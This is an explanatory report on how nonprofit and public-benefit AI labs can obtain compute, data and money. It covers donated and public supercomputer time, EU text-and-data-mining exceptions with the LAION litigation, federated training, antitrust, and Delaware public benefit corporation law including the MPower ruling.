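Donating computing time can cost a cloud company less than donating cash, because idle chips earn it nothing. These gifts usually come as credits, which work only on the donor's own service, often expire and cannot pay salaries. In November 2026, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). At $4.00 per GPU-hour, the credits would run about 50 GPUs for a year. Ai2 will use the gift to turn NeuralGCM, a weather model Google built, into an open-source climate tool. The public may benefit greatly, but Google also gets outside experts to improve its model.

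EleutherAI went further on donated compute than any other group of its kind. It began in 2020 as volunteers on a chat server who wanted to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. Google gave them time on its TPU chips, which they used to train GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave then supplied 96 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in February 2022. Renting 96 of the faster H100s for three months would cost about $420,000 at late-2026 prices, so a small company could afford such a gift. CoreWeave had a commercial reason to donate, because anyone who wanted to run a large open model would need to rent chips.

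EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in 2023, with support from Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva. By then the largest companies were training models far beyond what donated chips could produce, and EleutherAI shifted towards interpretability, training data and safety. In 2025 it released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it. Donated compute still supports influential research of this kind, but a lab cannot plan a five-year programme around a cloud company's spare capacity.

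Nonprofit labs can also get compute from public supercomputers. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme holds a yearly competition for time on the department's largest machines, which is free to researchers who publish their results. EleutherAI, Mila and the German nonprofit LAION won a joint allocation on the Summit machine, and their collaborators trained the RedPajama-INCITE language models on 3,072 of its older V100 GPUs.

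Each node on Frontier, Summit's successor, has four GPUs, so 500,000 node-hours comes to two million GPU-hours, or about 230 GPUs running all year. The lab has to share the machine, wait in a queue and adapt its software to AMD chips. It must also apply months ahead, which is a drawback because an AI research question can become outdated in that time.

Smaller projects can apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which the NSF has distributed computing time from agencies and companies since 2024. The law firm Torys (2026) describes a Canadian programme worth up to C$890 million to build public AI infrastructure that the country's researchers can use. Proposals to build it were due only in June 2026, so it may not be ready in time for a lab's experiments next year.

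### What happened at the Allen Institute

Ai2 has had almost every advantage a nonprofit lab could want, including a very rich founder, about 200 staff in early 2026 and a strong reputation for publishing its models with their data and code. In August 2025, it announced $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project, shared with four universities, to build open models for science (Ai2, 2025). Even if all $152 million went to renting B200s at $4.00 an hour, it would pay for only about 870 of them running continuously for the five years.

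The award made Ai2 less dependent on Paul Allen's estate, as GeekWire noted at the time, but did not end that dependence. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. In March 2026, GeekWire reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the fund was replacing general annual support with grants for individual proposals and would favour applied uses of AI over building foundation models. A spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

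Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left for Microsoft that month, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led Ai2's language models and the NSF project. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 had full funding when they left, but Microsoft could offer them much more compute, and a donor's change of priorities had apparently made their own line of work less secure.

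The NSF project survived, and in May 2026 its cluster of Nvidia B300 systems went into use at a site outside Austin, Texas, GeekWire reported. Nvidia has obvious reasons to support the project, since researchers who learn on the cluster become used to its hardware and software, and good open models give more people a reason to buy chips to run them on. The gift can still be a good one, but Ai2 would find it awkward to conclude halfway through the project that a competitor's chips suited science better.

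Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes a good case for funding this type of lab. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the effort in a training project goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. A closed company keeps most of what it learns from that work to itself, while an open lab can save other researchers from paying for the same experiments. Ai2 was still publishing at the end of November, when it began a week of releases that included tools for training models and for scientific research.

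### Earning money

A nonprofit can also sell products and services. Hwang and Lund note that only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are for-profit, so organisations without shareholders can grow large on what customers pay. An AI lab could charge for access to its models, evaluations or contract research. This income is often more useful than a grant because no donor restricts how the lab spends it.

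A charity pays federal tax at the ordinary corporate rate of 21% on profit above $1,000 from unrelated business, meaning work that does not substantially further its purpose. If a safety lab takes in $10 million from a customer-service chatbot that costs $6 million to run, it owes about $840,000. Spending the profit on safety research does not make the chatbot a related business.

The tax on unrelated business income does not apply to some kinds of income, including most royalties, interest and dividends, and payment for research done for a government. An organisation that exists mainly to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available can exempt all its research income. A lab that keeps its findings secret for a client probably cannot use that exemption.

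A nonprofit can also make money on shares it holds in companies. Apple bought Ai2's spin-off Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. A sale like that can fund a lab for years, but a lab can't count on one when it sets its budget.

### Borrowing

Like a company, a nonprofit can borrow from a bank if it can show how it will repay. Lenders look for steady income or property they could seize and resell, and a young lab has little of either. Its chips are poor collateral because they lose value quickly. A lab that borrowed $41 million at 8% to buy 500 GPUs would repay about $10 million a year for five years, and it would still need a donor or customers to cover the payments.

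A charity can borrow at a lower interest rate through tax-exempt bonds than through taxable debt. A state or local authority issues the bonds and lends the proceeds to the charity. Investors accept the lower rate because they pay no federal income tax on the interest. On $100 million, paying 4% instead of 6% saves $2 million a year. Hospitals and universities borrow this way in amounts from about $10 million to several hundred million.

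The conditions on these bonds suit buildings better than computers. The bonds' average term may not exceed 120% of the useful life of what they pay for, which is about six years for chips that last five. At least 95% of the money must serve the charity's own exempt work or a government's, and some research contracts with companies can breach that requirement. An established institute could sensibly pay for a data-centre building with bonds and for the chips with grants.

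Private foundations can also make programme-related investments, usually low-interest loans or loan guarantees. The investment's main purpose must be charitable, and earning a return cannot be a significant purpose. The foundation can count the money towards the roughly 5% of its assets that it must spend each year. These loans commonly range from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $10 million. Borrowing $10 million at 1% instead of 8% saves a lab $700,000 in the first year. Such a loan suits a lab that has signed a grant or contract but has to buy equipment before the money arrives.

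### Who polices a charity

The state attorney general is mainly responsible for policing a charity, and can investigate it, sue its directors, ask a court to remove them and try to stop a sale of its assets. The federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can tax improper payments from the charity to insiders and withdraw its tax exemption.

Officials rarely use these strong powers. The United States has about 1.3 million nonprofits, and Hwang and Lund, like Frazier, doubt whether attorneys general can watch them closely. The IRS examines well under 1% of charities' returns in a year, and it mainly looks for tax-exempt money being used for private gain. Neither an attorney general nor the IRS would be likely to question a lab that spent all its money honestly but on the wrong research.

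State attorneys general do act when a case is large and the public is angry. In 2002, the trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey considered a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, at a 42% premium for shareholders. The town of Hershey protested, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trust gave up the sale. More recently, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms with OpenAI that left its nonprofit board in control of the company. Neither case is much evidence of the protection a small lab's donors would get.

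Donors often cannot enforce the mission themselves, because in most states a donor who makes an unrestricted gift has no general right to sue over how the charity spends it. A large donor can get more protection through a written agreement to pay in stages, receive regular reports and have any unspent balance go to another charity if the lab abandons the agreed work. These terms also give the donor more power over the lab, so a founder should try to have several funders before agreeing to such terms with any one of them.

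## Sharing data and compute across organisations

A lab that cannot pay for all the data and compute it needs may be able to get some of it by working with other organisations. For example, a hospital may have millions of scans but nobody to train a model on them, while a nearby university has the researchers but only a few dozen GPUs. Legal form affects who will join such a partnership, which public computers it can use and, in Europe, what its members may copy from the internet.

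### Why some partners prefer a nonprofit

People who look after sensitive data worry about who will profit from it. In 2018, it emerged that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had given a start-up called Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides. Several hospital insiders held stakes in the company, and pathologists whose work had gone into the archive objected. A nonprofit has no equity, so the insiders could not have held stakes in one.

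When a company fails, its data can also pass to an owner nobody intended. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with DNA data from about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron bid for it, but a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won with an offer of $305 million. A failed AI company's creditors could sell its datasets in the same way, but a charity that closes must pass its assets on for charitable purposes.

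A lab's nonprofit status by itself gives weak protection to a hospital that shares data with it, since the lab may later set up a company, as OpenAI did. A careful hospital would write a contract that lists the permitted uses, forbids resale and requires the lab to delete the data if control of the lab changes. A benefit corporation can sign the same contract. American health privacy law doesn't favour nonprofits much either, because a hospital may share records stripped of identifying details with either a charity or a company. The nonprofit's advantage is mostly that partners trust it more, which can matter a great deal when a hospital's ethics board has to approve the project.

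### Who may use a public supercomputer

Governments often give away time on their supercomputers on condition that the results are open, and this condition can matter more than the applicant's legal form. France offers free time on Jean Zay, a national machine near Paris, to university and company researchers who publish their findings. The INCITE competition in the United States also accepts companies. A company that wants to keep its results secret can buy time on the Department of Energy's machines at full cost.

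Some programmes treat companies differently, and they count a benefit corporation as a company. Universities and nonprofits can apply directly to the National AI Research Resource pilot, while a start-up generally needs an existing federal grant. The European Union now offers start-ups and small firms free time on its EuroHPC supercomputers for commercial AI work.

### Three shared projects

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters released in July 2022, was an early test of what an open collaboration could build on a public supercomputer. About 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers, worked on it in a project called BigScience. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the project, and French public agencies gave it computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigScience never became a legal entity, so the agencies were supporting a collaboration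 led by a company. BLOOM handled 46 human languages, but Meta's much smaller LLaMA models outperformed it within a year, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

The Swiss model Apertus is a more recent attempt, led by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about three months and more than six million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at a time, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). At $2.00 an hour, the low price for a comparable H100, that would cost about $12 million.

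Sharing a machine with other scientists caused problems that a company with its own data centre would avoid. Coles and colleagues report that large-scale web crawling from the centre, partly to check which sites had opted out, looked to internet providers like a denial-of-service attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research would have suffered too. Preparing the training text also slowed the file system for other users. But the centre could temporarily move GPUs from other work to help the team meet its release deadline, which a lab with a fixed cluster could not have done.

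Apertus is still under development, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version released in October that also accepts images and audio. The team publishes the model's parameters, training data and code under licences that let companies build products on them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like theirs still trail models whose developers release only the parameters, which in turn trail the leading closed models.

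New York's Empire AI is a nonprofit consortium of universities and research institutes that share computing hardware. By 2025 the state, its members and private donors had committed more than $500 million to it. Its first computer, Alpha, went into use in Buffalo in late 2024 with 96 H100s, and the consortium designed the second, Beta, around 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At $5.9 million a rack, $500 million would buy only about 6,100 GPUs, and the money also has to cover a building, staff and years of running costs. A company cannot use the hardware as a member, whatever its charter says.

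The last column compares each project with the one-gigawatt site of about 427,000 GPUs described earlier.

| Project | GPUs | GPU-hours | Rough value of the compute | Time for a one-gigawatt site to supply the same GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1.08 million | €3 million | 2.5 hours |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Up to 4,096 | Over 6 million | $12 million at $2.00 an hour | 14 hours |
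| Empire AI's Beta, running for a year | 288 | 2.5 million | $10 million at $4.00 an hour | 6 hours |

The real gap is wider for BLOOM and Apertus, because a new site would have faster chips. Alps, the Swiss machine, was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers when *Apertus* (2025), the first report on the model, came out. Its main partition has 10,752 GPUs, about 2.5% of the number at the gigawatt site, and scientists in many other fields need them too. A nonprofit can do valuable research on public machines like this, but it could not train a frontier model on them.

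### Copying from the web under EU law

Legal form makes a clearer difference to data. Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital material for information such as patterns and trends. It usually involves copying the material, which requires the copyright owner's permission unless the law provides an exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive provides two exceptions. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, has published the directive's text alongside the official explanations.

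Article 3 allows research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, through a subscription or because the works are free to view online. Owners cannot opt out. Under Article 7, a contract cannot take this right away, as ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, stressed in a July statement. Owners may still protect their servers from overload.

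Anyone, including a company, can rely on Article 4 for any purpose. It stops applying once the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work, and for material on the public web the reservation has to be machine-readable. A contract can also override this exception, because Article 7 does not protect it. If a university institute and a benefit corporation both subscribe to a publisher's archive under terms that forbid mining, the institute may still mine the archive for its research, but the company has to negotiate for permission.

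Under Article 2, a research organisation's main goal must be scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must also be a nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by an EU member state. A benefit corporation that has never paid a dividend might try to qualify by reinvesting all its profits, but one that has promised investors a return would find that hard to argue. The public benefit in a Delaware charter would not by itself count as a recognised mission, because the company chooses it without any European government involved.

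Article 2 also excludes an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. If a chipmaker appointed most of a nonprofit's board and received each dataset six months before everyone else, the nonprofit could not rely on Article 3, however charitable its purpose. Funding alone does not exclude an organisation, and according to the directive's explanatory text, research organisations may work in partnerships with companies and use their tools.

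The advantage may also be narrower for a nonprofit that releases a general-purpose model, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of such models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs made under Article 4. The Apertus team went further than many developers by removing material from older crawls when a site had since opted out. American law makes no comparable distinction between companies and research organisations. Courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, and a nonprofit purpose helps the defendant but is not decisive.

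### The LAION case

The leading case on these exceptions concerns LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg. In 2021 it began building LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion images on the web with a description of each. LAION downloaded the images and used software to check that the descriptions matched them. Robert Kneschke sued over one of the images, a watermarked preview of his photograph from a stock agency whose website banned automated programs.

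Hamburg's Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It held that building a dataset can count as scientific research if researchers will use it to learn something later. LAION gave the dataset away, so its purpose was not commercial even though companies could also use it. The city's Higher Regional Court rejected the appeal in December 2025, finding that LAION could rely on the German versions of both Article 3 and Article 4 (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, press release, 2025).

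The two courts disagreed about whether the agency's ban was machine-readable. The Regional Court was inclined to think it was, because software can understand a ban written in ordinary English. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the appeal court found that Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret the ban in the second half of 2021. The same ban might well count today, because any good language model can read it. A company relying on Article 4 would therefore be unwise to ignore a ban just because the website owner wrote it in ordinary language.

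Kneschke then took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, whose account of the dispute appears in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). At the hearing on 3 September 2026, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining involves large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which could take a long time. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the German news site Zeitgeistish, gives 17 December as the date of the decision. The decision may be a referral rather than a final judgment.

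Neither Hamburg court decided whether training a model counts as text and data mining. A Munich court considered that question in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. According to the summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the German version of Article 4 covers copies made while assembling training data, but not copies made in the training itself. The court also held that a model that memorises a text contains a copy of it. An appeal is pending. The outcome matters to nonprofits because the research exception in Article 3 uses the same definition of mining, and will not protect their training if training falls outside that definition.

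### The "data laundering" objection

Some critics describe arrangements like LAION's as data laundering, in which a company pays a nonprofit to collect material under rules meant for research and then builds a commercial product from it. The technologist Andy Baio popularised the charge in 2022, shortly after Stability AI launched its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had helped to fund LAION, and Global Legal Post's *‘Surprise’ ruling in Germany as court sides with AI outfit* notes that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B. An illustrator whose work is in the dataset may receive nothing and then have to compete with the product.

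LAION's defenders can reply that the dataset was free to everyone, including Stability AI's competitors, and that it contains links to images, not the images themselves. A company that trains on it has to download the images and needs its own legal basis for doing so. Article 3 may excuse the nonprofit's copying, but that protection does not pass to the company, which still has to respect opt-outs under Article 4.

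This answer is convincing for a list of links, but less so if a nonprofit trains a whole model under Article 3 and then gives it to a company, because the company gets most of the value without copying the original works. The Munich ruling might help the owners of works that the model has memorised, but most works in a training set leave no recognisable copy in it.

The decisive-influence rule should prevent the worst abuses, but outsiders will find it hard to use. Kneschke argued that a company had influenced LAION by financing the dataset and employing some of LAION's members. He also produced a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder had allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The Regional Court said he had to prove decisive influence and had not done so. A photographer rarely has access to the emails or contracts that would prove it.

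A nonprofit can do much to avoid the suspicion by publishing its data to everyone on the same day, keeping its corporate funders off the board and honouring opt-outs even where the law doesn't require it. Honouring opt-outs leaves it with less data. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative avoided that problem by choosing books whose copyright had expired. It took money from Microsoft and OpenAI, and in 2025 released nearly a million volumes that anyone could use.

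### How companies pool

A company that cannot use a research exception can buy a licence. In 2024 the publisher News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism, in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A licence gives the buyer clear permission and may cover material that is not on the open web. Few nonprofits could pay that much, so a well-funded company may have better data than a nonprofit with stronger legal rights.

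Companies can also form a joint venture, a separate business to which each partner contributes money, data or chips, or they can pool their money through a charity. In 2018, Regeneron and several other drug companies agreed to pay for sequencing the genes of 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British medical research charity. The charity got data it could not otherwise have afforded, and the companies got exclusive use of the results for six to twelve months before other researchers could apply for them.

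Federated training lets partners build a model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. A coordinator sends everyone the same starting model. Each partner trains it on local data and sends back the changed parameters, and the coordinator averages them and begins another round. In the standard method, a partner's weight in the average depends on how much data it has:

new parameters = sum over all partners of (partner's examples ÷ total examples) × partner's parameters

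If one hospital has 30,000 scans and another has 10,000, the first hospital's version of the model counts for 75% of the average and the second's for 25%. Neither hospital sees the other's scans, but the parameters can still reveal something about them. Careful teams therefore encrypt the parameters or add random noise, which may make the model less accurate.

Ten competing drug companies tried this in MELLODY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022 on a budget of €18.4 million. They trained shared models on their confidential records of how millions of molecules behaved in tests. These models were up to 4% better at classifying molecules than those each company could train alone. The gain was modest for so much engineering, but the companies learned from one another's records, which they would never have handed over. Ai2's FlexOlmo, released in 2025, uses a related method for language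 models. Each data owner trains a separate module that joins a shared model, and can withdraw it later.

Rivals that pool data or compute must also obey antitrust law. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and a public benefit in a company's charter is no defence. Competing labs can usually share the results of safety tests, or build a dataset together that none could afford alone. They run a serious risk of breaking the law if they also discuss what to charge customers or how much computing capacity each will buy.

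An agreement among frontier labs to delay a dangerous model is a harder case, because it would also limit what customers can buy. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The labs could reasonably argue their situation is different, but they would want legal advice or government approval before signing.

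The law is more lenient towards joint research. In the US, partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing can limit any later antitrust damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition. In the EU, a joint research agreement between competitors can get an automatic exemption if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, so the two largest labs in a market might not qualify.

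### What a benefit corporation can join

A benefit corporation can take part in licences, joint ventures and federated training on the same terms as a nonprofit. It can also compete for time on many public machines if it is willing to publish. It can't normally use Article 3, join a consortium such as Empire AI, or receive data that the owner will share only with a nonprofit.

A company can get access to some of these resources by working with a university. The university might mine a collection of journals under Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, using engineers and chips supplied by the company, and publish what it finds. The company gets the results when everyone else does. Setting up its own nonprofit to do the mining is riskier, because the nonprofit would fail the decisive-influence test if the company appointed its board and saw the data first.

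How much these limits matter depends on what the lab lacks. A founder who needs material protected by European copyright, or data from cautious hospitals, has a strong reason to choose a nonprofit. Compute is a weaker reason. A lab that needs a few hundred GPUs can rent them with the money from a modest investment round, and no public pool is large enough for a lab that needs a frontier cluster.

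## Incorporating as a public benefit corporation

A lab that raises money from investors can still put a public purpose in its charter by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Jens Dammann calls the form "a bit of a paradigm shift" but stresses that it is still a for-profit corporation that can distribute profits to its shareholders.

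Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) are in eight short sections of its corporation law, numbered 361 to 368. They allow directors to put a mission ahead of profit in a particular decision, but do very little to make them do so.

### What the charter must contain

The charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. Scientific and technological effects count, so a lab could probably name progress in AI research as its specific benefit.

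The company may put "PBC" in its name, as Anthropic does. If it leaves the label out, it must tell anyone who buys new shares from it privately that it is a PBC.

The wording of the benefit matters more than these formalities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could cite those words to justify releasing a powerful model because it might speed up medical research, or withholding it because criminals might use it. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) examines the charters of the most economically significant PBCs of the time and finds most of the purposes too vague to have legal force, or even to help outsiders judge whether a company is keeping to its mission.

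The law firm Cooley advises companies to define the benefit precisely, because directors can weigh only the interests they have identified. A lab could promise in its charter to have outsiders test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to publish the results before release. Any shareholder could then check whether the lab had kept the promise. But a test that makes sense in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and changing the charter takes a shareholder vote. The best compromise is probably a broad purpose with one or two specific commitments that shareholders can check.

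### The balancing duty and the safe harbour

Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the named public benefit, but the code doesn't rank or weight them. A board that considers all three and then chooses the most profitable option has not obviously done anything wrong.

Section 365(b) also gives directors a safe harbour from liability. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested (the directors have no personal stake in it that conflicts with the company's interests), and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

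Owning shares does not normally count as a conflict of interest for a director of a public benefit corporation. A founder with $5 billion of stock can vote for the more profitable option and still be disinterested, even though the stock might affect how the founder chooses between profit and the public. This is a large gap in the duty at an AI lab, where several directors may owe most of their wealth to its shares.

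Another rule makes it hard to win damages from directors. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest counts as neither, unless the charter says otherwise. A founder who wants the duty to have more force can change this default in the charter, but good candidates may then refuse to join the board because they would be risking their own money on a judgment about which reasonable people disagree.

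### The report every two years

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit. The statement sets out the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did.

Delaware doesn't require a public benefit corporation to publish the statement it gives shareholders about its public benefit. An unlisted lab could therefore disclose a serious safety failure to only a few dozen investors. A listed company has so many shareholders that its statement would almost certainly become public. The charter or bylaws can require annual reports, publication or the use of an outside standard. Founders can add such a clause most easily before the first investors arrive, because they don't yet need anyone else's consent.

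### Joining and leaving by majority vote

Before August 2020, a Delaware company needed more than a simple majority vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. Shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC could demand that it buy their shares at a price set by a court. Delaware then abolished both rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). Switching in either direction now requires board approval and the votes of a simple majority of the outstanding shares.

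Before the 2020 changes, a lab needed two-thirds of the votes to stop being a public benefit corporation, so holders of just over a third could block the move. Now they need half. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) reports the criticism that the changes could win OpenAI praise for balancing profit with purpose while letting it escape accountability.

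Making it easier to give up PBC status made companies more willing to adopt it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon counted three listed PBCs in October 2020. By December 2023 there were 19, according to research by Dammann cited in Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025). Founders who prefer the old, higher voting threshold for leaving can write it into the charter, because Delaware allows a charter to require a larger majority than the law does.

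### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the people meant to receive the public benefit. Someone harmed by Anthropic's models could sue for negligence but could not enforce the charter against the board, even though it names humanity as the beneficiary. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that attorneys general cannot sue over the duty either, and added that nobody had ever held a PBC to account for neglecting its mission.

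The threshold is 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, so the stake required depends heavily on the company's value.

| Company | Value | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted start-up | $50 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic before listing, at its May 2026 valuation | $965 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic after listing | About $1.5 trillion | $2 million |

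The $965 billion valuation comes from Anthropic, and the later one from Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Before the listing, hardly anyone but the largest investors could have met the threshold alone. If 2% were still the only test, a plaintiff would now need about $30 billion of stock. Now that the company is listed, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each can bring a case together. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, they must normally have owned their shares when the directors made the decision, so a critic who buys shares after a scandal normally cannot sue over the decision that led to it.

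Shareholders who can sue to enforce the balancing duty have little financial reason to do so when a lab puts profit ahead of its mission. If the lab skimps on safety and earns more, its shareholders gain, and they would struggle to show that the company had lost anything. Any damages in a derivative suit would also go to the company rather than to them. Shareholders who think the board gives too much to the mission have a much stronger financial reason to sue, so the balancing duty is most useful to directors as a defence against them.

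### The MPower case

For 13 years, no Delaware court gave a written ruling on what PBC directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The first came in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a dispute about student loans. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) had to decide whether PBC directors must get the best price, as directors of an ordinary corporation must.

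That duty comes from a 1986 case about the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon, whose board had favoured a friendly bidder over a hostile one. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once a sale became inevitable, the directors' job was to get the highest price for shareholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty.

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to sell new shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they proposed to lend another $20 million in exchange for the right to turn the old debt into shares.

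The final price for that conversion was $2.25 a share, 85% below the $15.50 that investors had paid in 2021. The funds would own about 85% of the company, and the combined stake of all other shareholders would fall from 74.5% to 15%. Any other shareholder with 10% before the deal would have about 2% after it.

MPower's board appointed a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, which looked for an equally large financing that would dilute the shareholders less. Other investors had nine days to study the company's records and submit terms. A group of existing shareholders offered to raise $20 million, but Gordian turned them away.

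Holders of more than half the stock then objected in writing and asked for a vote, which MPower's chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without holding one. The funds agreed to lend about $28.1 million and got seven board seats and a veto over mergers, new shares and the hiring or firing of managers.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock, including the nonprofit Educational Testing Service, sued. They accused the committee of breaching its duty and the funds of helping it. Their main complaint was that Gordian had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

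Cook ruled that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not bind PBC directors, because they cannot pursue price alone while also balancing it against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbour, as the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They also could not argue that no sensible person would approve the deal, since MPower had received money it badly needed.

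The plaintiffs argued that the committee had never balanced the competing interests, but only in a later brief and without supporting facts. Cook noted that they could have demanded the company's internal records before suing. He dismissed their claims with prejudice, so they cannot file them again. The claim against the funds also failed, because the safe harbour treats the directors as having done their duty, so there was no breach for the funds to assist.

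Cook did not decide how closely a court should examine such a deal, because he thought the complaint would have failed under either the usual test or a stricter one. In an ordinary sale of control, judges apply the stricter test, "enhanced scrutiny", and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. Cook suggested that a version of it, in which judges ask whether the balancing was reasonable, might apply to PBCs. Even then, he reasoned, the plaintiffs would have had to allege that the committee failed to inform itself about all three interests, and they had complained only about the price.

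Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling, because the plaintiffs conceded so much and a higher court may interpret the law differently. Shareholders could bring a much stronger case if they first obtained the minutes and found no mention of students in them.

The ruling favors PBC directors, but it did little for MPower's mission. Cook did not have to decide whether the deal was good for students, because nobody had alleged that it was bad for them. With 85% of the shares and seven directors, the funds would also have more than enough votes to end MPower's PBC status.

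### A takeover bid for a lab

Suppose one bidder offers $60 billion in cash for an AI lab and plans to cut its safety testing, while another offers $50 billion and would keep the testing. If the lab is an ordinary corporation and its board has decided to sell, the directors generally have to accept the $60 billion offer. Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, wrote in a 2014 article quoted by Cook that a board in this position cannot consider which bidder would be better for customers or society. After the MPower ruling, the directors of a public benefit corporation can accept the $50 billion offer.

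The lab's directors would be wise to record their reasons. Cooley recommends minutes and board papers that cover the public benefit and the people affected as well as the price. The directors might ask each bidder for its testing plans, get outside advice on the risks, and write down why they thought the difference was worth $10 billion.

The shareholders could still reject the lower bid, because a merger normally needs the votes of a majority of the shares. PBC status may protect directors from losing a lawsuit, but shareholders could also replace them, unless somebody else controls the board seats, as Anthropic's trust does.

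Cyprus Mail reports that some legal experts consider listed PBCs more open to takeover, because a bidder can argue that the company has neglected profit. For example, a lab might be worth $50 billion if run only for profit, but trade at $40 billion because investors expect it to spend heavily on its mission. A bidder could pay $45 billion, giving shareholders a 12.5% gain, then abandon the mission and come out $5 billion ahead.

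A rescue like MPower's may be the more realistic danger for a lab that has committed to buying years of computing capacity. If the lab's revenue falls short, a lender or chip supplier could offer to keep it operating in exchange for most of its shares. The directors would have little time to find an alternative, and the MPower ruling would make it easier for them to accept.

### What directors of an ordinary corporation can already do

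The business judgment rule gives the board of an ordinary corporation wide discretion. Courts presume that a decision was sound if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A board that delays a model's release by three months for testing can justify the delay by citing the lawsuits and lost customers that a disaster would bring.

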